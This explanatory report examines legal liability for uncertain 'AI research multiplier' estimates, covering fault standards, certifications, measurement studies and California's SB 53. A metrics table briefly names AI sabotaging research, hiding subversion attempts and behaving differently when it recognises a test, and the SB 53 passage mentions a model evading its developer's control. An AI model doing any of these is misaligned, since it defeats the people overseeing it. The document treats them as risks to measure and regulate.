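# Legal liability for uncertain estimates in AI developers' reports

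## Certifying an estimate: falsity, fault and safe harbors

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them to do AI research, and governments may soon require these companies to report how much this speeds up the research. One measure is the AI research multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. A government that relies on such a figure will probably also want a certification, in which a named person signs a statement, under threat of penalty, that the report is accurate to some stated standard. But the multiplier is an estimate, and careful, honest people can get it wrong. Courts and legislatures have long faced the same problem with share prospectuses, tax valuations and government contracts, and have resolved it in different ways.

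Suppose a developer studies its last quarter and estimates that its multiplier was about 2.0, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.3, meaning it sees a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. Its research director certifies 2.0. A year later, a better study of the same quarter gives 3.0. Was the report false, and should the law punish anyone for it?

The later result should not have greatly surprised the developer. If the developer's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the interval well, it gave about a 9% chance that the true multiplier was 3.0 or more, and only about a 25% chance that it was within 10% of 2.0. So the director certified an estimate that was probably off by more than 10%, even though it was the best one available.

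### Falsity, materiality and state of mind

Whether the report was false depends first on its wording. "The multiplier was 2.0" is false if the true value was 3.0, but "Our best estimate is 2.0" stays true whatever anyone finds later, provided it really was the best estimate. The 3.0 is also an estimate with its own error, and a court would have to decide to treat it as the truth. Tax officials do this routinely. Under the United States Code's *Accuracy-Related and Fraud Penalties* (2011), they compare the value a taxpayer claimed with "the amount determined to be the correct amount". For income tax, overstating a property's value draws a penalty if the claimed value is 150% or more of the correct amount. For estate and gift tax, understating it draws a penalty if the claimed value is 65% or less. By these thresholds, claiming 2.0 when the correct value is 3.0 (67%) would narrowly avoid the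 understatement penalty, while claiming 3.0 when the correct value is 2.0 (150%) would draw the overstatement penalty.

An error is material if it was important enough to matter. The same tax provisions set a crude threshold for this, with no valuation penalty unless the resulting underpayment exceeds $5,000, or $10,000 for most corporations. *Chapter Introduction*, a training text for US defense contracting, gives a more flexible test, under which facts count if prudent buyers and sellers would expect them to affect the price significantly. For the developer, materiality depends on how the government uses the number. The gap between 2.0 and 3.0 would be material if extra inspections began at a multiplier of 2.5, but it might hardly matter if officials only plotted an industry trend.

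The speaker's state of mind can decide a case even after a court has found the statement false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court considered pharmacy chains that had billed government health programs, which often capped payment at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to the plaintiffs, the chains reported their full retail prices while believing that their discount prices were the usual ones. A trial court found SuperValu's claims false but ruled for the company because a reasonable person could have read the ambiguous phrase the company's way. The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning. Under the False Claims Act, the statute on defrauding the federal government, the test is what the company itself believed when it submitted the claims. "AI research multiplier" is at least as ambiguous as "usual and customary", and a court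 applying a similar statute could reject the same defense from a developer that chose a reading it thought was wrong.

### The fault standards

A fault standard is the state of mind, or the lack of care, that someone must prove before a court punishes a false statement.

Under strict liability, the speaker's honesty and care are no defense. The prosecutor or plaintiff must prove only that the statement was false and, where the law requires it, material. A developer that certified "the multiplier was 2.0" loses if the court finds that it was 3.0. Criminal lawyers distrust strict liability. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have borrowed from, confines it to minor violations and to statutes outside the code where a legislative purpose to impose it "plainly appears". Strict liability is more accepted in contract law. In the House of Lords case *Derry v Peek* (1889), Lord Bramwell,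 one of the judges, noted that a seller who breaks a warranty is liable whether or not there was fraud.

American tax law applies strict liability to one kind of estimate. Someone who donates property and claims at least twice its correct value owes a penalty of 40% of the resulting underpayment. Under the current text in OpenJurist's *26 U.S.C. § 6664*, neither good faith nor a professional appraisal is a defense; Congress removed the appraisal defense for these gross overstatements in 2006. The rule exempts shares with a ready market price, so it applies to the property that is hardest to value. This makes some sense, because a dishonest donor can also inflate the value of such property most easily.

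Under negligence, the plaintiff must also show that the speaker failed to take reasonable care, but need not show that anyone doubted the figure. (For a crime, the *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so an ordinary slip is not enough.) A regulation that the Internal Revenue Service (2014) applies to tax penalties illustrates how officials judge care. The most important factor is generally how much effort the taxpayer made to get the answer right. In one example, a taxpayer puts off the return until April 15, prepares it hastily and mails it before midnight. The taxpayer gets no protection, even though only some of the errors are in the taxpayer's favor.

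Under this standard, the developer's liability depends on how it arrived at 2.0. A planned study with a stated interval would probably pass, but a guess by two managers would not. The case is harder if a better method already existed but cost ten times as much, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have paid for it.

The *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the Supreme Court of the United States described reckless disregard under the False Claims Act in nearly the same terms. Some civil courts also count a risk so obvious that the speaker should have seen it, even if the speaker did not. If the developer had printed its interval beside the 2.0, it would not have disregarded the risk. If it certified the 2.0 without disclosing the interval, a plaintiff has a decent argument that it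 was reckless, and the developer's own study is the best evidence for that argument. The False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance, where a speaker aware of a substantial risk of falsity avoids checking. That would cover a developer that canceled the better study because it expected an unfavorable result.

Knowing falsity is the hardest to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the signer actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The developer in the example would not be liable, because it believed 2.0 was the best available figure when it signed, and the contrary study appeared a year later. A developer that certified 2.0 while holding an internal estimate of 3.0 would be liable.

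Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. The research director thought it about 75% likely that the true multiplier was more than a tenth away from 2.0. If a court read the bare figure as a claim that the multiplier was within a tenth of 2.0, the director arguably "knew" the claim was false, despite being honest. A sensible court would not read it that way, but adding the words "best estimate" would remove the doubt.

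The name of a fault standard can be misleading. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include recklessness and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge. Where a criminal statute names no fault standard, recklessness is enough by default under the Model Penal Code.

Each step from strict liability towards knowing falsity lets more false statements go unpunished. The Supreme Court gave the usual justification in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages. Speakers who are unsure where the legal line is, or who fear that a court will misjudge it, tend to leave lawful things unsaid. The Court therefore required proof of recklessness, accepting that this would make some dangerous speech harder to prosecute. The argument applies only partly to compulsory reports, because a developer with a duty to file cannot stay silent, though it may be able to say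 less.

### Good faith, reasonable basis and safe harbors

Good faith means that the speaker honestly believes the statement and does not mean to mislead. A reasonable basis is a matter of care, and means that the speaker has enough evidence and method behind an estimate to make it defensible when they give it. The two often go together, but the outcome of *Derry v Peek* depended on the difference. In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus stating that "the company has the right to use steam or mechanical motive power". The company still needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it except on parts of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for their belief. The House of Lords reversed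 that decision, holding that an honest belief without reasonable grounds is not fraud, although the lack of grounds may be evidence that the belief was not honest.

A developer that certified an estimate of 2.0 on a hunch, but sincerely believed it, would therefore have a defense to a claim of deceit. Sincere belief alone would not meet the general exception to American tax penalties, which requires reasonable cause as well as good faith.

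Conversely, an estimate can be defensible even though the person who certifies it does not believe it. Suppose two respectable methods give 2.0 and 3.0, and the developer certifies 2.0 while privately believing 3.0. An expert could still defend the 2.0 in court. The pharmacy chains argued, in effect, that a defensible figure should be enough, but their defense failed.

A safe harbor protects a statement from liability if the speaker has met set conditions. Adding one to a fault standard mainly makes liability more predictable. A developer can check a list of conditions before it signs, but if it is accused of carelessness, it has to wait for a court to examine its conduct, perhaps years later and with the 3.0 already in evidence. The United States Code has a rule of this type for the prices that related companies charge one another. Officials leave a price adjustment out of the penalty calculation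 if the company reasonably used a pricing method specified in the regulations, had the documentation when it filed, and hands it over within 30 days of a request. An equivalent for AI research would be a published list of acceptable ways to measure the multiplier, with protection for any developer that followed one and kept its records, whatever a later study found.

Someone can satisfy conditions of that sort without believing the result. A legislature can fix this by also requiring honest belief, but that brings back the inquiry into state of mind that the safe harbor was supposed to avoid. Other safe harbors depend on disclosure. The one in the 1995 American statute on company forecasts depends partly on warnings about what could go wrong. But disclosing uncertainty is not always a defense. The Treasury's rule on valuation penalties, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations),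 has an exception for reasonable cause and good faith but none for disclosure.

### Recorded facts, estimates and forecasts

The protections a multiplier can get from among these depend on what kind of statement it is. A recorded fact, such as the share of a developer's computing power that went to autonomous AI work, can be checked against records. A forecast is about the future, and later events will show whether it was right. An estimate of a present quantity is about something that already has a true value that nobody has recorded, such as what a painting was worth on the day its owner gave it to a museum. Documents often mix these kinds of statement. The tramway prospectus, for example, combined a claim about the company's existing rights with a forecast of a saving that was "fully expected" to follow.

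Under *Subpart 15.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor negotiating certain US government contracts certifies that its cost or pricing data are accurate, complete and current. The certificate does not cover the contractor's judgment about future costs. If the data are defective, the government can recover the amount by which they raised the price without proving dishonesty, and it can collect a further penalty if the contractor knowingly submitted defective data. If the data were sound and only the forecast was wrong, the contractor is not liable, and officials may not reprice the contract solely because the profit beat the forecast.

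Last quarter's multiplier is an estimate of a present quantity, like the value of the painting, so it fits neither side of that division. It is not a forecast, because the quarter is over, and no future event will reveal the figure. It is not a recorded fact either, because it compares the actual pace of research with the pace research would have had without AI. That unaided pace never occurred, so no log contains it, and researchers have to infer it by methods that often give different results. A safe harbor for forecasts may therefore not cover the multiplier, while a rule written for recorded facts would treat an honest error in it like a false entry in the accounts. A claim that the multiplier will reach 3.0 by next summer is a forecast, and one filing could easily contain both kinds of claim.

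### What the signer vouches for

A certifier can vouch for the number, for the method that produced it, or only for their own belief. Some forms combine these. In the water-permit certificate in the eCFR, the signer vouches for a system designed to ensure that qualified people gather and evaluate the information properly. The signer also vouches that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", but only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The City of Mesa's *Industrial Pretreatment Accuracy Certification* has almost the same text and ends with a warning of fine and imprisonment "for knowing violations". Such a certificate is closer to a guarantee that the signer inquired and honestly believed the answer than to a guarantee of the numbers.

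Stock analysts make a narrower certification under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), which the SEC adopted after news reports that some analysts had published opinions they did not hold. An analyst must certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views, but not that those views are right. If a report comes from a quantitative model and has no identified analyst, the firm may instead certify the method, by stating that the report accurately reflects the model. The SEC also warned that a certificate could be false if the headline rating contradicts the report's analysis. A developer would have the same problem if it put an estimate of 2.0 on the cover of a report whose evidence supported 3.0.

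Certifications of belief are hard to disprove. Lofchie's *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation* describes an analyst who kept a "BUY" rating on a company while saying in private messages that it deserved a downgrade. The SEC relied on those messages to suspend the analyst for a year and impose a $100,000 fine. Compliance Week reported that the analyst neither admitted nor denied the findings, and that Regulation AC had been "extremely quiet" in the 13 years since its adoption.

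In the running example, the 3.0 casts doubt only on a certificate of the number. A certificate of method holds up if the developer carried out the study as described, and a certificate of belief holds up unless someone finds messages like the analyst's. The director can sign either of these with less worry, but a certificate of belief gives the government little assurance that 2.0 is right.

Liability also depends on whose knowledge counts. The director may not have known that another team had its own estimate of 3.0. In contract pricing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation holds a company responsible for information reasonably available to it, even if its negotiators didn't personally know it. Without such a rule, a certificate "to the best of my knowledge" gives executives a reason not to find out. The water-permit form addresses this by having signers certify that they asked the people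 who run the system or gather the data.

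## Why honest measurements of AI research speed-up disagree

Two teams at the same company can study the same quarter, make no mistakes, and report speed-ups of 2.0 and 3.0. This can happen because nobody has settled what "how much AI speeds up our research" means, and the possible meanings give very different numbers. For example, in the second half of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three figures that could all be true at once: each of its engineers was producing over 45 times as much code as in 2024, Claude led about 26% of its research and development, and AI had made its research less than twice as fast.

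### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose an AI tool lets an engineer write in one hour the code that used to take ten, and coding used to fill half of the working week. Output per engineer could rise tenfold if the engineer keeps coding for the same number of hours. The time needed for each coding task falls by 90%. The share of work led by AI might be half. The AI research multiplier is a fourth quantity because it measures the pace of research as a whole.

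If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, a job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The whole therefore goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With s = 10 and p = 0.5, that gives 1.8. With p = 0.8, it gives 3.6. Even an infinitely fast tool could not push the first case past 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as ever.

The result depends heavily on p, the share of time that coding took before the tool arrived, and p is easy to measure wrongly. Afterwards, if the mix of finished work stays the same, coding takes up only about 9% of the engineer's time. An analyst who surveys staff today and puts 9% into the formula gets a multiplier of 1.09 instead of 1.8, even if every survey answer is accurate.

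AI research also needs computing power to run experiments, and speeding up engineers' work does not make the chips faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labor includes work by AI, and compute is the computing power available for research. If compute stays fixed, a 1.8-fold speed-up in researchers' work raises the pace of progress only 1.4-fold, and a 3.6-fold speed-up raises it 2.0-fold. The exponents are a judgment. With a labor exponent of 0.7, the 3.6-fold speed-up would raise the pace of progress 2.4-fold, and with an exponent of 0.4 it would raise it 1.7-fold.

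So a developer could honestly certify a speed-up of 1.8 or 1.4 for the tool in the example, depending on whether the report refers to how fast its researchers work or how fast its research progresses.

### How Anthropic produced its figures

The code figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Errors in such a document can expose a company to lawsuits from investors. The French trade publication LeMagIT based a headline on it, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude". Citing an amended version, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code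 per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

An outsider with access to the code records could probably recompute both numbers. Converting 45 into a multiplier is much harder, because it requires guessing what the extra code is worth. Suppose again that coding was half of the work. If code is useful only in fixed proportion to everything else researchers do, the multiplier cannot exceed 2, and most of the extra code adds nothing. If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives a multiplier of 6.7, the square root of 45. With computing power fixed, Greenblatt's exponents would lower that to 2.8. All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did in 2024, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code for the same job. Engineers also had some AI help in 2024, so the baseline doesn't show what they produced without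 it.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output, but according to the news site tokenfeed, it acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated their own productivity boost at about fourfold, and the company thought the real number was somewhat lower.

Staff surveys have also drawn outside criticism. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted from its own earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

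The 26% comes from a measure of how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this measure in September 2026, along with tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the calculation. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the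 work and fully autonomous in none.

One worry is that Claude was grading Claude. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor metrics like this one. The scale is also new. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, which rated over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 and described its list as a first attempt that might have missed some tasks.

Even a perfectly accurate rating would not produce a multiplier, because it does not measure s, how much faster AI makes the work it helps with. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and that AI makes this part ten times faster and helps with nothing else. The work as a whole then goes 1.3 times faster. If AI also doubles the speed of another 64% of the work, where it collaborates without leading, the whole goes 2.2 times faster. The steep rise since February is also hard to interpret, because a task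 adds to the 26% only once it crosses the line into "led by AI". A small improvement on many tasks just below that line can therefore raise the share a lot.

Anthropic has also estimated the overall effect. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also saw a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

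This is similar to the research director's problem with a certificate of 2.0. Anthropic's public statement agreed with its best estimate, but didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

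### A randomized trial of AI tools

The cleanest way to measure what AI contributes is to randomize whether people can use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. Since nothing else differed systematically between the two groups of tasks, the difference in completion times estimated the tools' effect.

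METR found that developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer, as quoted by the news site 4o4-ai. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They therefore believed they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they had worked 0.84 times as fast. Their estimate was about 1.5 times the measured speed, as large an error as certifying a speed-up of 3.0 when the true figure is 2.0.

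The slowdown is out of date as evidence about current tools, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker. The mismatch between perceived and measured speed is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys, although some of it may have come from inexperience with the tools.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and included new data in its February 2026 progress report. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates and considered the data too unreliable to measure it.

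Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back certain tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. Presumably AI helped most on these tasks, so leaving them out lowered the estimated speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and did other things while they waited, so it is unclear how many hours each task took.

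METR decided to change the design. A frontier developer that ran such a trial on its own researchers would face the same reluctance and would also lose some research progress.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

An analyst can look at how fast the models improve instead of asking what engineers do all day. Anthropic has argued that this rate is increasing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites evidence that includes METR's measure of how long a task AI can reliably complete on its own, based on the time a person would need. That length has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven.

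Even this comparison can be read in two ways. Progress is 1.75 times as fast as before if measured by how often task length doubles. But task length now grows eightfold per year, up from about 3.3-fold, so the yearly growth factor is 2.4 times as large.

Epoch AI, by contrast, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the task-length data, notes that Epoch's composite index of many benchmarks also shows the pace of progress about doubling, but in early 2024. If the pace jumped then and has held steady since, progress is faster than in 2023 but no faster than in 2025. The post also warns that the task-length trend could be an artifact of METR's choice of tasks, because they all involve coding, which AI developers focus on disproportionately.

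In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a more detailed estimate for a single company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

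Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That range is almost as wide as the interval of 1.2 to 3.3 in the research director's case, even though METR looked much more closely than most regulators could.

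The choice of companies in a dataset can make growth appear to accelerate, or hide a real acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a bigger part of the total. An industry-wide capability index could likewise rise faster even if no individual developer's progress sped up.

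A faster pace may have causes other than AI, so it does not directly give AI's multiplier. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it contributes a factor of about 1.7. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, which makes the factor less than 1.45.

Much of that dispute is about computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Whether AI should get credit for those purchases depends on what "without AI" means. They count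 towards the multiplier if the imaginary company without AI would never have made them, but not if it is assumed to have the same chips as the real one. Tadepalli's way of counting seems better suited to a regulator who wants to know what restricting compute would achieve, but neither way is wrong.

Measurements also differ in their baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers already had AI tools. If those tools had made research 1.1 times faster on average during that earlier period, METR's implied speed-up of 1.7 times would become about 1.9 times relative to having no AI tools.

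Outsiders can do little to settle these points because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the full evidence might not settle them, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

### Fourteen partial measures

If no single figure is reliable, a government could ask for several. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics and describes the weaknesses of each.

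| What a company would measure | A weakness that Chan and colleagues admit |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Benchmarks leave out long, ambiguous work, and their answers may leak into training data |
| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on the choice of tasks and the skill of the people |
| How often oversight catches deliberate sabotage in tests | Tests do not show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
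| Misaligned behavior in tests | Models may recognize a test and behave differently |
| Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | The fall may have causes other than AI |
| Staff views on AI use and time saved | Answers are subjective and may not match output |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | Time spent does not equal productivity |
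| Defects in work done by AI | Companies may define defects differently, and miss some |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Such attempts are hard to define, and AI may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Headcount also changes with funding and strategy |
| Division of compute among activities | Companies sort activities differently, and market demand shifts the division |
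| Compute as a share of research spending | Chip prices and bigger training runs also move it |
| What AI may do without human approval | Written permissions may not match practice |

Most of the fourteen metrics concern how much work AI does and how well people oversee it, which are only loosely linked to the pace of progress, and none is the multiplier itself. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over nearly every task while a single human job, such as setting the research direction, still limits the pace. Automating that last job would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress. For example, in the earlier formula with s = 10, automating 90% of the work makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and automating the remaining 10% makes it 10 times faster.

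Chan and colleagues also concede that many of the metrics lag behind events, so by the time one looks alarming there may be little time left to act. If companies define tasks differently, their figures will not be comparable. Since the companies would collect most of the data themselves, they could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organizations corroborate the results or run the surveys.

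The two entries on compute are probably the most promising for a regulator who wants an auditable measure. Companies already track compute closely to manage its cost, and spending on it appears in their accounts. Anthropic's September post broke down its compute use for one week in July. But Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors. They recommend that governments build systems for reporting it confidentially.

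### What better measurement could fix

More data will not resolve disagreement over definitions, but a rule-maker could end it by choosing one. Anthropic's scaling policy, as Chan and colleagues quote it, is more specific than most because it sets a threshold at compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which at least fixes the baseline. A law that requires developers to report the multiplier would also have to specify whether it measures the speed-up of researchers or of progress, and whether the comparison holds compute fixed. Otherwise, two developers with identical operations could report multipliers of 1.4 and 1.8 in good faith.

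Sampling error shrinks with more observations, and METR could in principle have recruited 1,600 developers instead of 16. It is harder to reduce when estimating the pace of progress at one company, because the company has released a limited number of models since October 2025. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the estimate also varied with the choice of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, a slightly wider range than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More data would do little to reduce that variation. Fixing the method in advance would make the estimate more predictable, though not necessarily more accurate.

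Self-report bias is the easiest of these problems to fix. A developer can time tasks instead of asking people how long they seemed to take, and can have outsiders, rather than its own model, rate automation. These measures cost money, and the latest METR trial shows that timing gets harder when people supervise several agents at once. But some judgments cannot be replaced with logged data, including METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

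Measurement cannot fully show how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Randomizing which tasks are done with AI gives a fair comparison for those tasks, but the multiplier covers the whole company, and no developer is likely to run a second copy of itself without AI for a quarter. Randomizing by team would help somewhat, but the teams without AI would still benefit from code, data and ideas that other teams had produced with it. Someone therefore has to model the company's progress without AI, using assumptions like Greenblatt's exponents. Even with perfect records, a developer could report a multiplier of 1.7 where an equally careful analyst would report 1.4. An auditor could check whether each had followed the method it described, but could not determine which estimate was right.

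## What AI laws now punish in developers' statements

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on what developers of powerful AI models must disclose. All four laws punish some false statements, so a developer that puts an AI research multiplier in a risk report could have to defend the number, even though none of the laws requires a multiplier by name. An honest developer would probably win if it had been careful, but could lose under any of the four laws if it had been careless.

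### California's ban and its exemption

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before, it counts as a large frontier developer. It must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk, and must not make false statements about whether it follows that framework.

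The ban also covers statements outside official filings, such as those in interviews or blog posts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025).

On its own, this wording would come close to strict liability, because it contains nothing about what the speaker knew or how careful they were. But the law exempts a statement if it was both "reasonable under the circumstances" and made "in good faith". Suppose the research director tells the state that the multiplier was 2.0, and a later study gives 3.0. If the 2.0 came from a planned study and the director believed it, the exemption applies. If two managers guessed it, the director's belief in it is not enough. The exemption also fails if the director reported a defensible 2.0 while believing the multiplier was 3.0. The reasonableness requirement makes this stricter than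 the rule in *Derry v Peek*, where honest belief alone defeated a claim of deceit.

SB 53 punishes negligence as well as dishonesty, much like the American tax penalties that excuse only taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. The clause does not make clear who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, and that could decide a close case.

The exemption doesn't list acceptable methods, so a developer can't check before it speaks whether it has a safe harbor. A court couldn't tell much from the number alone either. METR's reasonable analyses of a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so neither 2.0 nor 3.0 is absurd on its face. The court would have to examine how the developer reached its figure and what it disclosed about the uncertainty. If a developer's own study gave a range of 1.2 to 3.3, reporting only "2.0" might be misleading even if 2.0 turned out to be right.

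Legislators added the exemption late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Legislators also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules and required developers to send the state confidential summaries instead. The latest amendments had gone into print only the week before the hearing, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

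Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. That is a fair description of the bill as a whole, but without the exemption, the state could have sued over an estimate that was honest and careful but wrong.

### Does a research multiplier count?

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

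Faster research is none of these things. A developer that writes "AI doubled the pace of our research last quarter" in a job advertisement has probably said nothing about catastrophic risk, so the ban would not apply even if the claim were made up. Other laws, such as those protecting investors, might apply.

The answer changes if the developer uses the multiplier to argue that its models are safe. A framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and some developers tie a threshold to research speed. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is compressing two years of past progress into one. If a developer announces that it has not crossed such a threshold, it is making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk and probably also about whether it follows its framework. The threshold helps determine which errors are material.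 If the threshold is 2, the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters a great deal, but the difference between 3.0 and 3.5 may not matter.

For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report publicly claimed a speed-up of less than twofold. A critic could call that claim misleading because the private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic could answer that it believed the claim and had evidence for it. On those facts, the exemption would probably protect the company, even though METR thought the true figure might already be past the threshold.

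Whether the ban covers a developer's multiplier therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to put in its framework. A developer whose framework never mentions research speed can publish nearly any multiplier without breaking SB 53. Oddly, the ban can apply to the multiplier of a more careful developer that ties its safety case to research speed.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risk. The law lets developers design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Research speed does not seem to have been the drafters' main concern. The report lists AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges California still has to respond to.

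### Summaries of "any assessment"

Developers speed up their research by using AI internally, so a multiplier for that speedup would fit most naturally into another part of SB 53. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. Does a developer that has made no assessment owe a summary?

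"Any assessment" most naturally means whatever assessments the developer has made, so a developer that made none has nothing to summarize. One could argue that a quarterly duty to summarize makes little sense unless developers assess the risk regularly, but this provision does not order them to.

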